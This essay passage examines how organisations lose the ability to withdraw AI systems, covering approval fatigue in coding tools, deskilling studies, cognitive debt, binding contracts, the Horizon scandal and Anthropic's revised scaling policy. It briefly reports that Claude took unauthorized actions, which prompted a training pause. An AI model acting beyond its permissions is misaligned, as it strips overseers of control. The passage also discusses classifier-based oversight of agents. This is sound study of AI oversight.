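Organisations then hand over more tasks to cut costs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) presents a theoretical model, without data, in which an organisation gives a task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lowest cost after adjusting for risk. Unless some rule reserves a share for people, the whole task moves as soon as the AI system becomes even slightly cheaper. The adjusted cost includes the risk that the system is unreliable, breaks a rule or damages the organisation's reputation, but not the loss of people who could take the task back. A manager who reasons this way will hand over each kind of claim at the right moment by the model's standard and may still end up with no fallback.

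Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, add a feedback effect, which is also only theoretical. The more work an organisation sends to a system, the more its other procedures adapt to that system, making the system the natural place to send the next task. The benefits agency sent the system simple claims first. Once the application form matched the fields the system reads, sending it the harder claims was cheaper than keeping a separate form for the assessors.

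### When approval becomes a formality

An approval step can stay in place long after it has stopped catching anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the tool's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped checking. By contrast, people reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work.

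A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than a programmer with a live database, and Anthropic was also making the case for a change to its product. But low stakes don't easily explain why refusals declined over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

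Anthropic responded by delegating the approval as well, to an automated classifier that blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. From 14 August 2026, the company made the classifier the default reviewer on most of its subscription plans. On those numbers, it is a much better reviewer than the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the tool goes back to asking the user, who by then may not have reviewed a command for weeks.

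At the benefits agency, the signature on each refusal still reassures the minister. Shu and Wei describe a general pattern in which people who review a machine's proposals instead of deciding for themselves keep the legal and moral responsibility on paper, while it gets harder to say who is responsible in practice. Assessors who sign proposals also get little practice at reading a file from scratch and reaching a decision.

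Relying on AI can make people's unaided work worse within a single sitting. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people fraction problems and randomly assigned 191 of them an AI assistant, which would supply a solution to anyone who typed "answer?". Once the assistant was no longer available, those people did worse than the rest and gave up sooner. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it was cheaper to get, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. This is weaker evidence of harm, because people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help.

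*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports another experiment, which found no clear loss. People played a game better while they had AI help, and without it they did about as well as people who had never had help. But they rated their own unassisted success higher than the people who had never had help rated theirs. If assessors misjudge themselves in the same way, asking them whether they could still do the job is a poor way to find out.

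### Whether experts lose their skill

The most discussed evidence that experts get worse after using AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was installed with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the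 first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they had the software, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards on days when it was off. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it.

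A serious rival explanation is that the doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this omission important. Zhou also notes that the patients before and after differed in several ways, and that adjustment probably didn't remove all of the effect of these differences.

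One of the study's secondary results makes the rival explanation more plausible. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had the software. Either the loss of skill more than cancelled the software's help, or something else lowered everyone's detection rate in those months. Advanced adenomas matter most to patients, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

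*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
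|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved with the software. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed detectably from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds up to 24% lower than before, but not a fall as large as the Polish one. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

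Both results could be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have ignored the software and so never come to rely on it, since it didn't help them and some found its alert sound disturbing.

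The rest of the medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on lost skill, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal commentary, cites as reassuring work by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over that time could hide a loss of skill.

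*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) regards aviation as the best-established guide to how automation affects experts. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If benefits assessors are like pilots, then after several years of signing proposals they would still remember how to look up a rule and calculate a payment. But they would be slower to notice that a doctor's letter describes a good week in a bad year, which is what the agency would need them to do if it took the work back.

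### People who never learn the skill

Experts can lose a skill through lack of practice, but trainees who rely on AI from the beginning never acquire it. Medical educators call this *never-skilling*, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). The newer assessors at the benefits agency, who have only ever reviewed the system's proposals, are in this position.

Shen and Tamkin tested how this happens in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study done for Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. More than half had at least seven years' experience, so the study resembled the learning that programmers often do on the job. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

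The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skills people need most when they supervise an AI system. The researchers attribute this to the mistakes that the group without AI made and had to fix alone. The AI group finished only slightly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and the difference could easily be chance. All 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

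How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants had it write everything, and they were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. Four others kept asking it to find and fix their errors, and they were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

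The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* stresses that the experiment covered about an hour's work with a chat assistant. It didn't show whether the gap would last. Agents that do most of the work unprompted could widen it, since even composing a question takes some thought. The pilot studies are also relevant to withdrawing AI, because 35% of the people told to work without it in the first pilot used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to get a group that worked without AI.

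Ordinary work records would not have revealed the gap. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site that doesn't police AI use, and linked them to contests that ban it and supervise entrants in person. Two people can submit equally good work on the site even if one uses AI to practise more and the other uses it to avoid practising. Yao's findings suggest that the supervised qualifying rounds admit the first and screen out the second. The benefits agency has no such test, so it can't tell from its count of signed proposals which assessors could have written one themselves.

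### How long it would take to rebuild the staff

The agency shrank from 900 assessors to 40 mainly by dismissing people. A more cautious agency might dismiss nobody but stop recruiting, since the system leaves beginners with little to do. If it starts with 100 assessors and 15% leave each year, it has 61 after three years and 44 after five.

To withdraw, it would have to train replacements. Suppose that training takes a year, that each experienced assessor can teach two recruits at a time, and that 15% of assessors and recruits still leave each year. If all the remaining assessors teach, their number grows by a factor of 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 a year. If half teach and half decide claims, it grows by a factor of 0.85 × 2 = 1.7.

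| Years without hiring | Assessors left | Years to get back to 100 if all teach | Years to get back to 100 if half teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

Ignoring the rounding to whole years, each year without hiring adds about two months to the rebuilding if everyone teaches, and nearly four if half do. This steady rise is much like that of the exit cost in the race between learning and lock-in. The estimates are low because they leave out the time to recruit and assume that everyone who stays can still assess a claim from scratch. If half of the 44 need retraining themselves, getting back to 100 takes two years instead of one, even with every capable assessor teaching. The calculation no longer applies once the last capable assessor has left, because nobody remains to teach.

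For the benefits agency, going from forty assessors back to nine hundred would take four years if every assessor taught and six if half did. In the meantime, it would have to keep using a system it knows is wrongly refusing people, or leave their claims undecided. It could give its forty assessors the claims from people with fluctuating illnesses, where the system does worst, but they can't teach while they are working on claims. A firm that withdraws a customer-service chatbot can hire people who learned the work elsewhere. The agency can't, because nobody outside it assesses disability claims under its rules.

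The evidence is mixed on whether employers in general have stopped hiring beginners because of AI. Some studies find weaker employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, while others find little sign that AI is the cause. Banerjee and colleagues warn against reading too much into exposure, because firms may not adopt AI even where it can do the task, and may adopt it without cutting any jobs.

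Hiring figures don't measure whether an organisation could take work back, since it can keep recruiting and teach the recruits only to operate the system. Companies collect data on a huge scale about how people use the skills they already have, but these data don't show whether the next generation is acquiring skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this blind spot the *stock–formation gap*. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper argues that nobody is in a good position to notice if AI is eroding learning at scale, but it doesn't claim that this is already happening.

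### Software that nobody on the staff understands

An organisation can also come to depend on what an AI system has already made. The benefits agency's programmers used coding agents to write the software that passes results to the payments office and the housing department. If the agency cancels its claims system, that software stays, and somebody has to change it before it can pass on human decisions. This is likely to become common. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

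*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) defines *cognitive debt* as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software, which leaves people unable to change it safely. Teams sometimes take on this debt knowingly. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers described accepting code because it ran, intending to understand it later. When it broke, some had an agent repair it too. One explained that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then relied on automated tests to tell whether the repair had worked.

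Practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reported that this debt can go unnoticed as long as the software works and passes its tests. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), it often comes to light only when someone other than the person who prompted the AI has to extend the code. Withdrawing the AI creates this situation, and by then the organisation is already short of time and people.

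No one knows how widespread this is. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies have tested whether developers understand particular pieces of software. It also describes a well-known experiment on cognitive debt, which studied essay writing and had 54 participants, only 18 of whom took part in the final session. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* adds that developers have always worked with inherited systems, libraries they only half understood and solutions they copied from websites. The main change is the pace, since agents produce code in larger pieces and faster than reviewers can read it.

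The agency can replace its coding tool fairly easily, because a rival company's agent can read the code too, but it can't so easily do without one. Even a capable agent may be unable to recover what the same paper calls intent, meaning the reasons behind a design. For example, the software might hold any first payment above a certain sum for two days. An agent can find that rule in seconds. But if nobody recorded whether the rule was added to catch fraud, to satisfy the bank or by mistake, neither the agent nor the staff can tell whether it is safe to remove.

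### How much of the loss matters

Losing some skills matters little. Few people regret that most accountants can't add long columns by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the few worrying studies about AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way, and notes that a person working with an AI system is often more capable than the person was alone. Shen and Tamkin similarly left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a web search or an AI assistant can easily correct small syntax errors.

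This argument is strongest when an organisation will never need to stop using its AI system. An agency that is certain to keep its system doesn't need assessors who can work without it, just as a hospital whose software is always on has little reason to worry about what its doctors would find without it. But a reversible decision leaves open whether the agency will keep the system. A skill becomes obsolete only when the chance of needing it again, multiplied by the harm of not having it, is less than the cost of maintaining it. Even if the agency never stops using the system, it needs people who can judge the system's work, because otherwise it wouldn't know if it had a reason to stop.

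The objection that people can relearn has some support. The Norwegian doctors performed as well without the software as they had before using it, and pilots who lean on automation largely keep their manual skills. But both cases concern trained people who went on doing the job, so they are weak evidence about an assessor who left five years ago and no evidence about one who never learned. For those assessors, the length of the training course is a better guide to how long taking the work back would require.

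AI can shorten that course, which may be the best reason for optimism. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning classroom. The tutor made its students do the reasoning themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that high-school mathematics students given unrestricted AI help later performed worse without it, but a tutor that guided students step by step avoided most of the harm. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* likewise thought AI could reduce cognitive debt as well as cause it, because it can explain unfamiliar code.

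By the same staffing calculation, if AI tutors let each assessor teach four recruits instead of two, the benefits agency could get from forty assessors back to nine hundred in three years instead of four. If the tutors instead cut the course from a year to six months, with each assessor still teaching two recruits, it would take two years. A minister who would rule out four years of unsound decisions or unpaid claims might accept two. The agency would need to choose its tutor carefully, because one built on the same model as the claims system might teach the recruits to refuse the same people.

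## How public promises, contracts and laws make backing out costly

Even if the benefits agency had kept up the skills of all nine hundred assessors, it could struggle to drop its AI system. The director who bought the system would have to admit a mistake, and the minister would have to contradict earlier speeches. The agency would have a signed contract with the supplier, and by then a regulation might require automated assessment. The evidence on these obstacles is uneven. Many contracts state exactly what it costs to leave them, but psychologists have had trouble replicating the best-known experiment on why people stand by their own mistakes.

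### Standing by one's own mistake

*Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action when one is personally responsible for it. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a working paper published as an article in 1976, Staw (1974) had business students play a company executive. Some chose which of the company's two main divisions should get 10 million dollars for research, while others read that a previous executive had made the choice. All then learned how the chosen division had fared and decided how much of a further 20 million dollars to give it. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave it about 13 million on average. The other groups, including those who had inherited a bad choice, gave it less than 10 million.

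Staw's result has mostly not replicated well. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation; participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support. FORRT's database entry on the original experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. If the effect is real, it is probably weaker than Staw found, or depends more on circumstances.

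An agency may also have a good reason to keep a disappointing system, because a high exit cost can make staying the better choice, as in the earlier example of hysteresis. Outsiders who see only that the agency kept the system can't tell whether the director was protecting a reputation or had calculated that keeping it was better.

Business spending on AI is ambiguous in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Companies that keep spending after such a result might be escalating, or might expect the next models to pay off. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on its models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were escalating.

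In Staw's study, students who inherited a bad decision put less money into it than students who had made it themselves. The agency could therefore ask someone who had no part in buying the system to decide each year whether to keep it. This takes little effort, so it would be worth doing even if the effect is small.

### The price of a public retreat

Leaders may also suffer for backing down in public. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) makes the classic argument for this in international relations. It models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two governments, in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers *audience costs*, meaning punishment by people at home, and these costs grow as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who was bluffing would therefore want to give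 up early, so staying in the contest gives the other side evidence that the threat is serious.

Scholars still disagree about how often this happens. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) describes heated debates over whether audiences punish leaders for backing down and over how to find out. In survey experiments, people tend to disapprove of an imaginary president who makes a threat and then drops it. But researchers who searched real crises since 1945 found hardly any in which audience costs played much part. Leaders seldom made threats so clear that they couldn't get out of them, and the public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matched an earlier speech.

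The historical record would contain few cases even if the costs of backing out were large, because leaders who fear punishment will avoid the retreats that would provoke it.

The historical evidence is mildly encouraging for the minister in charge of disability support. If the minister has told parliament that the system is fairer than any assessor, critics will repeat that claim when the minister drops the system. But voters who want disabled people to get their money may not care much about the contradiction. The greater danger may be that the minister overestimates the embarrassment and keeps the system running to avoid it.

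Several AI companies have announced what they will do if their models become dangerous, partly so that backing out would be embarrassing.

### Contracts that outlast the decision

Contracts can make leaving costly even when nobody feels psychological pressure to stay. Suppose the agency pays its supplier 20 million a year. If it can cancel at short notice, it can spend that money on assessors' salaries instead. But if it has signed for five years and leaves after two, it still owes the supplier 60 million on top of the salaries. The agency may have had a sensible reason to sign the longer contract, such as a lower price or a guarantee that the supplier would keep the system running.

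Some of the largest such commitments on record bind an AI developer. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a draft prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Reuters saw in September 2026. The company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing with six partners over a decade. For about 80% of this, it either could not cancel or would have to pay even if it did not use the computers. If Anthropic spends less with Google than the $111.1 billion it has promised, it must pay the difference, and its agreement with Amazon has similar terms. It can leave its $31.4 billion agreement with Microsoft only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it.

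By 10 November, the disclosed total had risen to 900.9 billion dollars, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, 70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Some of the commitments are less firm. A week earlier, 213.8 billion of the 895.4 billion then disclosed, just under a quarter, was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

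Anthropic's customers have made no such commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time. If something keeps them from leaving, it is more likely to be lost skills or rebuilt procedures than a contract. Anthropic itself might have the staff and the technical means to slow down, but it would still have to pay for computers.

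The payments are large even for Anthropic. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 17.0 billion dollars, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Four quarters at that rate would bring in 68 billion, slightly less than the 70.7 billion due. Revenue growth would help the company meet the payments, but a long halt in releases would make that harder. These terms don't forbid a halt, and the company could use idle computers for safety research. But once it has to pay for a computer anyway, training another model on it costs very little extra.

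Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's company xAI could be worth up to 84.5 billion dollars, but Anthropic can cancel most of them with 90 days' notice. Anthropic told investors that it needed its commitments because demand for advanced AI will probably exceed the supply of computing power. A firm that expects a shortage will give up flexibility to secure its share.

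### Policies that create their own defenders

A public policy can become harder to remove as it ages. The political scientist Paul Pierson explained why in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A new policy gives some groups money or status, which gives them a reason and the means to organise in its defence. Officials build offices and routines around it. People make long-term choices that depend on it, such as saving less because they expect a state pension. Abolishing the policy years later would disrupt all these arrangements, including those of people who never supported it.

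Pierson's best-known evidence concerns pensions under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who both wanted to shrink the state. Thatcher's government sharply cut an earnings-related pension that had started only in 1978, before many people depended on it. Reagan could do far less to Social Security, which had been paying monthly pensions since 1940. Today's workers fund today's pensions, so a switch to private saving would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries also differ in other ways; for example, a British prime minister with a majority can pass laws that an American president can't.

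At the benefits agency, the AI system's defenders would include the supplier, the housing department and the many claimants whom the system pays correctly within a day. Those claimants would have good reason to oppose a return to long queues, and they probably outnumber the people the system wrongly refuses. Political resistance to withdrawing an AI system is therefore not always a sign that something has gone wrong.

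The same process can also make a safeguard hard to remove. Anthropic published a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk in 2023, and other companies then published similar documents. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers of the most advanced models to have such frameworks. Anthropic can still rewrite its policy whenever it likes, but it can no longer drop it without replacing it.

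### The Horizon convictions

The Post Office Horizon scandal shows how much harm can follow when the law assumes that computers are reliable. The Post Office, which the British government owns, runs many of its branches through self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999, it had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible, and prosecuted hundreds of people. Horizon was conventional software, not AI, but relying on its figures to convict people was a decision to trust it.

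Until 1999, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as computers became familiar, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A presumption in common law, the rules that judges develop, replaced it: a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

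Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, stresses that courts need presumptions of this kind, because even simple cases would become unmanageable without them. A judge presumes that a contract is genuine, for example, until somebody shows that it is fake. A defendant can likewise overturn the presumption about computers with evidence.

The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and the records of known faults. A subpostmaster who saw money vanish from the accounts could say that the computer must be wrong, but usually couldn't show how. After the repeal, subpostmasters had to produce evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to show that the computer was working properly. This also made faults harder to discover, because each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was sound. But the courts had assumed that from the start, so the Post Office's growing record of successful prosecutions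 was almost worthless as evidence of it.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data. In December 2019, after several hundred subpostmasters had sued, a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024, nearly 25 years after Horizon's introduction. The Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon at the time. It could stop prosecuting whenever it chose, but undoing the convictions took lawsuits, appeals and an Act of Parliament.

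The presumption that computer evidence is reliable has outlasted the convictions. The government called for evidence on reforming it in January 2025, and in September 2026 its website listed the call as closed and showed no outcome. In March 2026, peers in the House of Lords discussed handling the issue through the rules of court procedure. Lord Beamish, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), objected that this would leave in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. The rule that Parliament repealed in 1999 had protected people who didn't yet know they would need it, so few had a reason to defend it. The presumption that replaced it saves prosecutors work in every case that involves a computer record.

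AI would make the burden heavier. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the government that even a software expert may struggle to explain how a machine-learning system works, let alone a defendant without that expertise, and argued for shifting the burden of proof on digital evidence. Investigators could eventually trace Horizon's errors to bugs, but an AI system can be wrong about a particular person while working as its makers intended. If the benefits agency prosecuted a claimant for fraud because its system had flagged her, she might prove that the system misjudges one case in twenty and still have no evidence that it malfunctioned in hers.

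### Promises to stop

A public promise to stop can also protect the ability to reverse course. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes an escape clause that at first covered only an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

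On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports. It turned stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it promised to follow if it could be confident that other developers were doing so.

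Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But longer studies had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished. It also appeared that no company could meet the strictest security standard without government help.

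Holden Karnofsky had helped to devise such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that any rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people making it foresee the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they don't. He also thought the old policy had distorted the company's assessment of risk. Williams and Freund explain that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger ruinously expensive safeguards or a pause. Promising a burdensome response to bad news can therefore make people less willing to look for it.

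Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one commenter recalled that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the policy. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself so that it couldn't change course later. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

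Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's new policy but later came round to it. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also recognized that Anthropic had given up a credible signal, because a pause under the old policy would have shown that it thought the danger serious. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while the company carries on would not have the same effect.

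Anthropic then slowed down anyway. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after incidents with its models, the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that no incident had prompted the delay. He also announced a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research on making later ones more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

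A company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders then have little evidence that the pause is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a large deception. After Anthropic's earlier slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions.

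The financial penalty for caution may be smaller than companies fear. When OpenAI held back a large training run, *Will Anthropic slow down* (Heath, 2026) suggested that the market would react strongly if a listed company did the same. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it was delaying training of its latest model over safety concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A single day's price change is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a pause with no end date.

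### Why some promises need to be hard to break

Audience costs can make a company keep a promise only if the audience includes people whose money, labour or permission the company needs. Anthropic could drop its public promise to pause if its models became too dangerous by publishing a new document. It can't drop its promise to pay Google for a certain amount of computing, because Google can take it to court. The people who felt let down in February could complain, decline to work at Anthropic or trust it less, but none of that prevented the company from raising 81 billion dollars in November in the largest stock-market launch on record.

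Even an enforceable promise can fail if it binds only one side. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Suppose that two companies face these payoffs:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
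| **Company slows down** | 6 each | Company 0, rival 8 |
| **Company races** | Company 8, rival 0 | 2 each |

Without promises, the company and its rival both race and get 2 each. Suppose the company signs a contract to pay a penalty of 3 if it ever races. It will then slow down whatever its rival does, because racing would bring it 5 instead of 6 if the rival slows down, and minus 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival can therefore race and collect 8 while the company gets nothing, which is Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

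A conditional promise works better. Suppose the company can see its rival's choice before making its own, and incurs the penalty only if it races when the rival has slowed down. If the rival slows down, the company will too, because it gets 6 instead of the 5 it would get by racing. If the rival races, the company will also race. The rival therefore gets 6 by slowing down and 2 by racing, so it slows down. Both end up with 6, and the company doesn't incur the penalty.

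This works only if the company can't cancel the penalty. If it could, it would race as soon as its rival had slowed down, to get 8. The rival would expect this and race from the start, so both would get 2 again. The company is therefore better off for having given up an option. The earlier result that option value is never negative doesn't apply here, because rivals respond to what the company might do later. That result concerned an owner deciding about a tract of land, which isn't affected by what the owner might do later.

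Anthropic's present policy resembles the conditional promise, since it commits the company to following the stricter recommendations if other developers do. But it has no penalty that anyone else can enforce, and outsiders have limited means of checking what each company is doing. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies, argued that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation. Amodei's November essay calls for a law that would require testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would bind all the developers in a country, and none of them could repeal it alone, but it would not cover developers abroad.

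The model also assumes that slowing down is good for both companies and that they know it. But the people who write a binding promise can misjudge, and a promise that nobody can break will preserve their errors. This risk would be greatest for treaties that AI systems enforce. The English presumption about computers was far easier to change than such a treaty would be, and it has still survived a scandal. This is why there is interest in exit clauses and expiry dates, which let people leave a commitment on terms they set in advance.

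A promise that is hard to break could help the benefits agency keep its fallback of assessing claims by hand. The agency needs people to spend a year learning to do this, and no other employer wants the skill. Few will train if they expect the next budget to abolish their jobs, so the agency might have to guarantee their posts for ten years, in contracts that a new minister would find expensive to cancel. The agency would give up some control over its payroll in order to keep control over its AI system. If the minister said that the agency could reverse any of its decisions at any time, recruits would have reason to doubt the guarantee.

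## How shared infrastructure makes leaving a collective problem

With enough assessors on guaranteed contracts, the benefits agency could decide claims by hand again. But the housing department sets rents from the AI system's results, which its computers read in the supplier's format. If the agency went back to written decisions, the housing department would have to change its software or do without the information. When organisations share a technology, how hard it is for each to leave depends partly on what the others do. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, mainly by looking at keyboards and railways. They still disagree about how often a whole market gets stuck with a technology its users would be better off leaving.

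### How a small lead becomes permanent

A technology has *increasing returns* when each new adopter makes it more attractive to the next. This can happen because its makers learn from experience, or because people want to use what their partners use. Arthur (1989) built the best-known model of the results in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

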